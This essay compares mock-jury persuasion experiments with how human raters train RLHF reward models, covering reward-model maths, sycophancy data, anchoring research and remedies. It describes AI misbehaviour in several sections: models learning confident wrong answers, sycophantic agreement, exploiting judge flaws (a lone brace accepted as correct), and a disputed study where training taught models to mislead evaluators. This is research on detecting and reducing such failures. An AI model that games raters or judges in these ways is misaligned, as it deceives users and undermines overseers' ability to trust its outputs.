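# What experiments on persuading juries imply for reward models trained on human judgements

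## Reward models, human raters and jury experiments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's opinions of their outputs. People called raters compare answers written by a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict how highly people would rate any given answer, and further training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Raters often cannot check what they read, so they may choose an answer because it is right or because it is persuasive, and the record of their choice does not show which.

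Jurors face a similar difficulty. They decide cases based on what witnesses and lawyers tell them, and since the 1950s psychologists have tested what sways them, mostly using volunteers who play jurors in simulated trials ("mock jurors"). One experiment from each field allows a rough comparison of the two situations.

For the rating experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction called for an authoritative, persuasive answer, and another for a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers.

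Ross and colleagues, whose work Bornstein (1999) reviews in *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, showed mock jurors a 50-minute video of a simulated drug possession trial and varied the age of the key witness, who was 8, 21 or 74. The jurors found the 21-year-old less credible than either the child or the elderly witness, but their verdicts did not differ with the witness's age. The same pattern appeared when people read the trial as a 15-page transcript.

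In both cases the researchers wanted to know how much a judgement depends on the source's manner or identity and how much on what the source said. The drug trial also gives reason for caution, because opinions of the witness changed while decisions did not, and a reward model normally learns only from decisions. The experiments found that crowdworkers miss errors in assertive answers and that mock jurors find a 74-year-old witness more credible than a 21-year-old. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot would gain trust by writing like a 74-year-old, so that claim is an inference from mock jurors to raters.

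### From comparisons to a reward score

Developers publish little about how they collect preferences. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent public preference datasets, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure for one of them in detail in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. A rater sees a conversation between a user and a chatbot, followed by two replies from different models, which average about 1,700 characters each. The rater places the pair on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", or marks that neither reply is valid, and writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. Raters may search the web but may not use AI tools. Three to five people judge each pair independently. The developers then keep the three judgements that agree best, discard pairs on which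 those three differ by more than two steps, and average the three judgements for each remaining pair. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, and more than 6,400 people took part.

These raters agree closely (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because outlying judgements were removed. High agreement also doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because if a confident tone sways every rater the same way, they will agree more.

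For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters in five countries followed their own opinions rather than an external rubric. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the decisions every developer has to make (who rates, by which criteria, how to validate the ratings, and whether to average out disagreement) and notes that technical reports often justify them only partly or not at all.

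Whatever the procedure, most reward models rest on the same assumption about how choices relate to quality, the Bradley–Terry model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a form equivalent to this one:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are single numbers for how good raters consider each answer. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the higher-reward answer. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, a reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 in A's favour means that 73% choose A, and a gap of 2 means 88%.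 Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change them, so a reward score can't be read as an absolute grade.

To fit the model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number per answer. For each comparison in the dataset they compute a penalty, −log(logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), with β fixed at 1, and they adjust the model to minimise the average penalty. The penalty is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

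Training labels omit much of the information in raters' judgements. Developers often reduce a graded judgement to a plain win or loss, as Lambert notes of an early project with an eight-step scale. The label also leaves out the rater's reasons, such as how much they valued caution or concision. The reward model has to infer what winning answers have in common, so confident wording can earn reward if it is common among them.

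Random mistakes by raters do little harm here. Suppose that 90% of careful judges would choose the better of two answers, and that each label then has a one-in-five chance of being flipped. The better answer still wins 74% of the time, so with enough labels the reward model will rank the pair correctly. Now suppose that the worse answer sounds more confident and sways enough raters to win 55% of the time. The reward model will rank the pair incorrectly, and more labels of the same sort will only make the wrong estimate more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the general argument for errors caused by raters' stress: independent errors centred on the true preference average out as the data grow, while errors that consistently lean one way can survive averaging even if the raters never influence one another. A constant β treats all error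 as random noise, and Horter and colleagues propose lowering it for comparisons that look biased.

The important question is therefore how much human error leans in one direction. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. If that is right, jury experiments are less informative about reward models. But he also warns that human data contains many subtle biases, such as judging an answer by its opening, favouring length and rewarding flattery. Jury research is evidence about which of these claims deserves more weight when the rater cannot check the answer.

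### How a mock-jury experiment works

In a jury experiment, the researcher prepares two or more versions of one case that differ in a single feature, such as how confident a witness sounds, and assigns each participant a version at random. Participants then give a verdict, an estimate of the probability of guilt or a sum in damages. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the feature. Its effect is harder to isolate in records of real trials, because cases with confident witnesses differ from cases with hesitant ones in many other ways.

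Jury experiments give up realism. Bornstein went through the first twenty years of the journal *Law and Human Behavior* and found 113 jury simulations. Students played the jurors in 65% of them, 55% presented the trial in writing, and two used live actors. The share with students rose over the period. Many later researchers have recruited participants online, which brings in older people but gives less control over their attention. Participants often don't deliberate, and nobody goes to prison or pays damages because of what they decide.

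Some researchers have tested whether these shortcuts change the results. Bornstein found 26 studies that compared students with other adults. Verdicts differed in five, usually because the students were more lenient. General leniency is harmless for most purposes because it affects both versions of the case alike. A feature that influences students but not other people would undermine the inference, but only two of the 26 studies found anything like that. In one of them, Cutler, Penrod and Dexter examined ten features of eyewitness evidence. Students and experienced jurors reacted differently to two of the ten, neither of which was the witness's confidence. The medium used to present the case also mattered little. It changed verdicts in three of eleven studies, and not in a consistent direction.

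This is only weak reassurance, because a small study can easily miss a real difference, and a tally of significant and non-significant results does not show how large the missed differences might be. Nobody had varied both the participants and the medium within one experiment. Later comparisons have also been less reassuring. In a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sex offender, a representative sample was more punitive than students and more persuaded by a clinical expert. In a related pair of experiments, the offender's attorney acknowledged the jurors' emotions and urged them to weigh the evidence thoughtfully. This made undergraduates more lenient, but the effect did not reappear in a more realistic sample, so a remedy that works on students may not work on other people.

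There is less evidence from real jurors than from mock ones. Interviews with jurors after their trials tend to support the simulations, since real jurors, like mock ones, understand the judge's instructions poorly. Heuer and Penrod ran experiments in actual trials, varying whether jurors could take notes or ask questions. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of juries that deliberated, some real and some mock. It found that the strength of the evidence was among the factors with a consistent effect, so jurors respond to the facts as well as to persuasion.

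How much realism a jury simulation needs depends on its purpose. *Jury Simulation Goals* (2014) distinguishes building theory, describing how juries perform and improving the jury process; for basic theory, a well-controlled experiment matters most, while describing real juries requires realistic conditions. A participant who reads a short transcript alone, clicks on a verdict and collects a small payment resembles a crowdworker fairly closely, though not a juror. Several common criticisms of mock-jury research therefore matter less when the results are applied to people who rate AI outputs, although this is a judgement based on resemblance and has not been measured.

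### Reading the results

Jury studies report results in dollars, years and percentages, so researchers compare them using an effect size, written d or g (g corrects for small samples). The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their average. If one group of mock jurors awards $130,000 on average, another awards $100,000 and the standard deviation is $100,000, then d = 0.3.

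A more intuitive way to express d is the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between two such people averages d standard deviations and has a standard deviation of √2. The chance is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 50% at d = 0, about 58% at d = 0.3, about 64% at d = 0.5 and about 74% at d = 0.9.

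The 58% figure compares two different people who each saw one version, whereas a rater sees both, so it is not the share of raters who would prefer one answer to another. If the manipulation added exactly 0.3 standard deviations to every juror's award, anyone who judged both versions independently would give more to the same one each time, a rate of 100%. If a person who saw the versions side by side spotted the irrelevant feature and ignored it, the rate would return to 50%. An effect size measures an influence relative to ordinary disagreement between people, so rates of pairwise preference have to come from experiments on pairs.

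To assess remedies, we also need to distinguish sensitivity from scepticism. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells strong evidence from weak, or right answers from wrong ones. Scepticism is a reduction in belief, whether the evidence is strong or weak. The conviction rates below are invented to show the difference.

| | Weak case | Strong case | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
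| Remedy that raises sensitivity | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| Remedy that raises scepticism only | 25% | 55% | 30 points |

An experimenter who tested only the weak case would see convictions fall from 40% to 25% under either remedy and might call both a success. To tell the remedies apart, the experimenter would also need to test a strong case.

Scepticism may be valuable in itself in court, since the law treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. But it achieves almost nothing in a pairwise comparison, because a rater who marks both answers down by the same amount leaves r(A) − r(B) unchanged. If the rater marks down only confident-sounding answers, the labels change, but correct confident answers are penalised along with wrong ones, and a cautious wrong answer can beat a confident right one.

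### How raters differ from jurors

Jurors may hear one case for days, whereas raters judge many items, often very quickly. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items in each of two datasets and spent a little under a minute per item, excluding long pauses. Raters took longer in *PlaylistEval* (2026), with a median of 7 to 11 minutes to compare answers about long videos, even though software had already picked out the key moments. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators look for shortcuts and so rely on surface qualities such as fluency, which take less effort to judge than facts. If so, tactics that work on jurors should work at least as well on hurried raters. A rater's bad habit can also affect more decisions than a juror's, because one rater may label a hundred items while a juror hears a single trial.

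Jurors also discuss the case with each other. One may have noticed what another missed, and a juror has to defend a view to people who disagree. Raters usually work alone, and their judgements are combined only by averaging.

In a trial, each side also has a lawyer whose job is to expose the weaknesses of the other's case. A rater sees two answers, but neither contains criticism of the other, and both may contain the same error. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than its rival, and sometimes every answer is wrong.

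Raters also have some advantages over jurors. Those who worked on HelpSteer3-Preference could look up doubtful claims, which courts generally forbid jurors to do, and those who judged scientific questions needed a relevant degree.

The most important difference is how the persuasion happens. A lawyer prepares a case with limited knowledge of the jurors and gets one verdict at the end. In RLHF, a language model produces many answers, a reward model trained on raters' past judgements scores each one, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. If the raters share a systematic error, the reward model can learn it and training can then exploit it. Exploiting flaws in a reward is called reward hacking, and the narrower case where the flaw comes from the judges' systematic errors could be called judge hacking. Developers usually limit this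 process by adding a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Still, the effects in jury experiments come from tactics that a researcher thought of in advance, and training might find stronger ones, or ones that nobody has tried on a jury.

### Three tests for a remedy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error among the problems it wants researchers to solve. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda assumes that an output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, and that the model is trained on the judgements of raters who have less expertise than it does. Several of the proposed remedies resemble court procedure. Raters might discuss an item before they judge it, pool their votes or take more time, or one copy of the model might point out the flaws in another's argument. Other remedies, such as giving more weight to judgements that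 a rater feels sure of, have no obvious counterpart in a jury room.

In one item on the list, AISI observes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI systems offer similar signals. In Hosking's experiment, however, tone misled people. These observations are compatible, because confidence is informative when it rises and falls with accuracy. A training process that rewards confident wording in itself would weaken that link.

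A remedy from the courtroom has to pass three tests before it is worth adopting.

An intervention to help raters judge persuasive answers has to raise their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, researchers need items with known right answers, and the persuasive answer must be right in some items and wrong in others. Otherwise they cannot distinguish a rater who has become more discerning from one who has only become suspicious of persuasive writing.

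Any remedy has to fit the time available per item. Raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* took about six minutes per item in total when they went back and explained their reasoning aloud. At that rate, the same budget would cover roughly a sixth as many comparisons, and the random error in an average would grow about two and a half times. The remedy can still be worthwhile if it removes an error that raters share, because collecting more labels would not remove it. AISI similarly asks whether more time for reflection helps after accounting for the smaller amount of data.

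A remedy also has to keep working once a model trains against it. Warning raters about confident tone might work on today's answers but fail after the model has learned to win approval another way, perhaps with a neater story or a more precise-looking number. Jury experiments cannot settle this, because no lawyer in them rehearses thousands of times before the same jurors. The test requires training a model on judgements made with the remedy in place, then checking independently whether its answers have become more accurate or only more convincing.

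## How errors in human judgement enter training

A mild preference that many raters share can become a strong habit in the model trained on their judgements. If raters choose the more confident of two answers slightly more often than its content justifies, the reward model scores confident answers slightly too high, and training makes them more common. Training a model to sound confident is usually easier than training it to be correct, because it can phrase any answer confidently but can answer a hard question correctly only if it has some way of finding the answer.

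### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a correct answer scores 1.0 on the Bradley–Terry scale with β = 1, and a confident tone adds 0.4. If two answers are equally correct, the confident one wins logistic(0.4), or 60% of the time. A confident wrong answer scores 0.4 and a hedged correct one scores 1.0, so the wrong one wins logistic(−0.6), or 35% of the time. These raters are biased towards confidence, but they still usually prefer the correct answer.

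Now suppose errors are hard to spot, so the weight on correctness falls to 0.3. The confident wrong answer beats the hedged right one logistic(0.1), or 52%, of the time. The raters like confidence as much as before, but they have lost most of the information about correctness that used to outweigh it.

To see what training does with these scores, we can use the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The number k is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when developers let the model move further from its starting point. Take a hard question that the untrained model answers correctly 2% of the time, and let half of its answers sound confident whether or not they are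 right. With k = 5, the results are:

| | Before training | After, if correctness earns 1.0 | After, if correctness earns 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 75% | 8% |
| Confident | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Confident and wrong | 49% | 22% | 81% |

Confidence rises to 88% whether or not raters can spot errors, since it earns the same 0.4 either way. The share of confident wrong answers falls by more than half when raters can spot errors, but rises to 81% when they can't. Accuracy improves even when they can't, from 2% to 8%, so a developer who checked only whether accuracy had risen would see progress.

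Training of this kind can only make the kinds of answers a model already gives more frequent. The model starts out giving many confident answers and very few correct ones, so a confident tone is easier for it to learn than correctness.

Training can favour even an answer that makes no claim, because the model need not intend to deceive the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained small models on maths problems with another language model as the judge. Some judges accepted a single opening brace, "{", as a correct answer. The researchers planted a small number of these answers in the models' earlier training data, and in some runs reinforcement then made the brace a common reply.

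### Random errors and shared errors

Random mistakes mostly average out, and they barely change the balance between tone and correctness. If careless clicking flips a quarter of the labels in the first version of the worked example, the reward model's learned weights on tone and correctness shrink from 0.4 and 1.0 to about 0.2 and 0.47. Both roughly halve, so the four kinds of answer stay in the same order.

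In experiments with deliberately corrupted labels, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models stayed competitive with those trained on uncorrupted labels even when a quarter of the labels were random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) had earlier found reward models fairly robust to flipped preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested shifting all the ratings by the same amount, which made almost no difference because the shift cancels when the reward model compares two answers. Errors do harm when they depend on some feature of the answer, such as its tone.

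These tests probably make real data look better than it is, because they spread the errors evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Mistakes are therefore most frequent where correctness already has the least influence on the rater's choice.

The size of a shared error matters as well as its direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied training in which an automatic checker marks the answers. The researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that had a particular feature, such as the word "Certainly". When the checker always made this mistake, training stalled at a mediocre level or, with some triggers, collapsed. When it made the mistake half the time, training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. A wrong answer with the feature then scored half a point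 on average, while a right answer could score a full point, so the model still gained more by answering correctly. Similarly, training in the worked example starts to go wrong when the reward for tone approaches the reward for correctness, or when the model can't find the right answer at all.

### When optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result about sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user who is wrong. For weak optimisation, it reduces to a simple approximation:

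change in agreement ≈ k · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here p is the share of the untrained model's answers that agree with the user's mistake. If the model never agrees (p = 0), training has no agreeing answers to reinforce. Otherwise, agreement rises when agreeing answers receive higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, comparing averages is no longer enough to predict the result, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest.

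The gap in reward comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Even if most raters prefer agreement in most of these comparisons, the reward may not favour it, because the reward model works with log-odds (the inverse of the logistic function), which give extra weight to lopsided results. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative, and the reward will favour correction. A few cases in which raters firmly reject a falsehood can therefore offset many in which they mildly prefer it.

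To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates, which optimises harder against the same reward model, made sycophancy more common on prompts where the agreeing replies had the higher average score and less common on the rest.

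### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues made the most direct attempt to follow the whole chain in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained language models with RLHF and had people judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

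One task, QuALITY, consists of questions about long passages. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. 35 freelancers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. The other task, APPS, consists of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

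After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment, while accuracy barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. It rose by a similar amount in a second QuALITY experiment, which used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so reduced effort does not explain the rise. But the trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent, their invented evidence was more plausible, and their wrong programs were harder to read and tended to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. As a control, the researchers trained models on true correctness. Accuracy then improved, and people accepted the remaining errors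 far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found what they regard as major bugs. The training code cut the QuALITY passages so short that, in almost nine cases out of ten, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not determine whether its answers were correct.

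They corrected one experiment, which used QuALITY and the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced the original language model with a newer one, and required it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, compared with 50% for guessing, and they found no evidence for the original claim. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the choice of model or prompt.

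The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text, and that truncation is common in practice. I think this only partly defends the paper, because its title and abstract are about a standard RLHF pipeline.

 

Chandna and colleagues criticise the training but did not repeat the human evaluation, so a narrower finding stands. People who had the passage and three minutes accepted more wrong answers from the model after this training than before it. In terms of the worked example, the QuALITY training gave correctness a weight near zero, and persuasiveness grew. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because developers normally let both models see the text in question. It is less clear whether the APPS result holds, because the code also cut about a third of the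 problem descriptions and nobody has reported a corrected run.

### Agreement in preference data

Researchers can also check directly which kinds of answers raters chose. In an early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, on 23 features. It then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters chose an answer. The largest effects were about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

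In a separate test, crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive endorsement of a misconception and a correction that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Claude 2 was itself trained on both human and AI judgements, and it scored the endorsement above the correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, so human feedback can't be the only cause.

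Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid user claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer endorsed what the user had said. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of a test sample. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

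| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The later data confirm that raters favour agreement but weaken the claim that they simply like flattery. In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral one. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case, because its voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was wrong. Raters in Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims.

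Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who judge replies to their own prompts reward agreement more than other raters do, because they share the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena's figure fits the conjecture, since its users judge replies to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a test.

If most users in a dataset are right, raters will have good reason to choose answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that the reward model may then learn to reward agreement in general, which would produce sycophancy without any error by the raters.

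### What reward models exaggerate

Some biases are stronger in the reward model than in people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, they compared the models' preferences on 100 pairs of answers with the majority vote of three people. The two conflicted in 39.4% of evaluations.

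That conflict rate doesn't by itself prove that the reward model exaggerated the raters' preference for jargon. In the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two answers had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that copied this preference exactly would add a small bonus for jargon, so if two answers differed in nothing else, it would always score the one with jargon higher. If three people each chose that answer with a probability of 54.4%, a majority would favor it in only 57% of pairs. The reward model would conflict with the majority in the other 43%, even though it had exaggerated nothing.

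Other results in the study are harder to explain this way. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which shouldn't happen if people and models are biased in the same direction. Across the five features, the correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked what the model rewarded. Part of the difference may be because the participants who judged the rewritten pairs were not the raters who produced the training data. The rewriting may also have made the features easier to notice.

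The preference for list formatting looks more like one that people share. Raters in the training data chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the reward models conflicted with the human majority in only about 15% of the rewritten pairs. Reward models favoured the version that exaggerated agreement with the user about as often as people did, but general-purpose language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

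Testing a reward model on questions with known right answers avoids having to decide whose preferences count. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one in more than half of cases. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a model had got right, the models favoured the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

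Their results on length show that not every bias comes from raters. An older reward model favoured long answers, as earlier research would predict. The developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove that preference, and these models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a correction can also push optimisation towards other biases.

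A bias in a trained model is weak evidence that human raters share it. To attribute the bias to raters, researchers need to find it in the raters' own choices. They also need to test the trained model's outputs on people to tell whether those outputs mislead people or only cause errors in the reward model's scores.

### How quickly exploitation grows

Recent experiments on judge hacking mostly use AI judges, which researchers can query thousands of times. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school maths problems, with a language model's verdict as the only reward. The judges saw each solution but no answer key. They accepted more and more of the models' answers, while the accuracy of those answers stayed flat or fell. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy dropped from 33% to 25%.

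Judges that started with higher sensitivity ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and model determines how quickly the model starts exploiting the judge. The main comparisons went against that idea, but there were too few pairings to settle the question.

A judge usually has several flaws, and the first one that training exploits isn't necessarily the one that misleads the judge most often. Lyu and colleagues predicted the order by multiplying two rates: how often the untrained model produces a given kind of bad answer, and how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the flaw with the highest product was exploited first. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first flaw correctly in only six. Exploitation also began sooner when the product was higher, roughly in proportion.

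The trick occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and rewards those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, a trick may be the only answer the judge accepts, so training reinforces it more strongly than on an easy problem, where many correct answers also score well.

These were small models trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, and an AI judge may repeat its mistakes more consistently than a group of people would. If the pattern carries over to reward models trained on human judgements, the most worrying tactics are those that language models already use often and raters often accept, particularly on questions where right answers are rare. Confident wording is an obvious candidate. Jury experiments can help estimate how readily people accept a weak claim when it comes with a precise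 number, a good story or an expert's title. They can't show how often a language model will make such a claim, so developers have to measure that on the model itself.

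## Anchoring on stated numbers

A number that people see shortly before they estimate something tends to pull their estimate towards it. Psychologists call the number an anchor and the pull anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* gives examples ranging from estimates of the mean temperature in Antarctica to estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war. In court, the anchor is often the sum the plaintiff's lawyer asks for. A rater may see an anchor when an answer ends with a claim to be 95% certain, or when the rating form already shows a suggested score.

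Anchors can raise or lower estimates, and they affect professionals as well as lay people. In an experiment that *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* reviews, judges estimated the damages they would award for a serious injury. The half who first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for falling below a $75,000 minimum awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) describes an experiment in which mentioning a legal cap raised awards. Canadian judges who were reminded that the law caps awards for pain and suffering at $300,000 awarded about $100,000, twice as much as judges who got no reminder.

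### The size of the effect

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 93 effects from 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of whom were legal professionals or law students. The average effect was d = 0.58 in experiments that compared an anchor with no anchor, and d = 0.91 in experiments that compared a high anchor with a low one. These effects correspond to chances of about 66% and 74% that a random member of one group awards more than a random member of the other, though the percentages are approximate because a few very large awards skew the real data.

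Both averages are probably too high, because small studies with striking results seem overrepresented. A standard correction, which estimates how many weak results are missing and adds them back, reduces the effects to 0.40 and 0.62. That correction is unreliable when the studies differ as much as these do.

A broader meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 effects from all fields and finds an average of g = 0.825, which remains large after allowing for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between its results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average poorly predicts the effect in any particular setting. The effect was smaller, or absent, when people only happened to see the number, when the number referred to something other than what they were estimating, or when it was random. Incentives and debiasing procedures were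 also associated with smaller effects.

Most of these exceptions would not stop a rater from anchoring on a chatbot's score for its own answer. The score is about what the rater has to judge, may use the same scale, and seems informative. A date or a price elsewhere in the answer should affect the rater's judgement much less.

The legal studies are less reassuring about random numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which participants gave sentences closer to a prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random. Across all the studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, legally irrelevant numbers had nearly as large an effect (0.52) as relevant ones (0.59). However, the irrelevant numbers included awards in unrelated cases, which still give some idea of how large awards tend to be. The results of the two meta-analyses may therefore differ less than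 they appear to.

### Whether absurd demands backfire

Chapman and Bornstein (1996) tested whether plaintiffs win more by asking for absurd sums, in a study recounted in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* The 56 mock jurors considered a case about a birth-control pill in which the plaintiff asked for one of four sums between $100 and $1 billion. Awards rose with the demand across the whole range. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated effect sizes of 1.23, 1.94 and 2.47 for the three higher demands compared with the lowest.

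These figures are imprecise because each group had so few people, and the confidence interval around the first includes zero. Because d measures the shift in awards relative to their ordinary spread, an effect of 2.47 does not mean that jurors awarded close to a billion dollars.

According to Plaintiff Magazine's *The psychology of asking a jury for a damage award*, Marti and Wissler (2000) found that larger demands raised awards only up to a point. Their mock jurors heard a demand for $1.5 million, $15 million or $25 million for pain and suffering. Awards were lowest after the $1.5 million demand and highest after the $15 million demand. They fell in between after the $25 million demand, which people saw as overreaching.

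The meta-analysis is loosely consistent with this pattern. Medium-sized anchors had the largest effects and the most extreme anchors had smaller ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

Real jurors appear harder to anchor than participants in experiments. *Damage Anchors on Real Juries* (Diamond, Murphy and colleagues, 2011) examined deliberations in 31 cases in which the jury awarded damages. Jurors often thought the plaintiff's demand was outrageous, and demands for pain and suffering influenced them less than demands based on objective evidence such as bills. The demands weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't isolate their effect as an experiment could. But it suggests that experiments in which participants read a short summary alone may overstate how far a jury would follow an extreme number.

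That lone participant is closer to a rater than to a juror, though, and raters also lack one of the jurors' defences. Dollar demands have no upper limit, so a demand can be ridiculous enough to discredit its source, as a demand for a billion dollars can. On a ten-point scale, the highest score a model can give its own answer is 10, which is an ordinary score, so raters will seldom see a number that outlandish.

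### Numbers that mean something

An anchor may also help people put a number on an opinion they already hold. Valerie Hans and Valerie Reyna propose that jurors first decide whether the plaintiff deserves any money, then whether the award should be low, medium or high, and then look for a sum that fits. On this account, a number has more influence if it helps jurors understand what counts as a lot of money.

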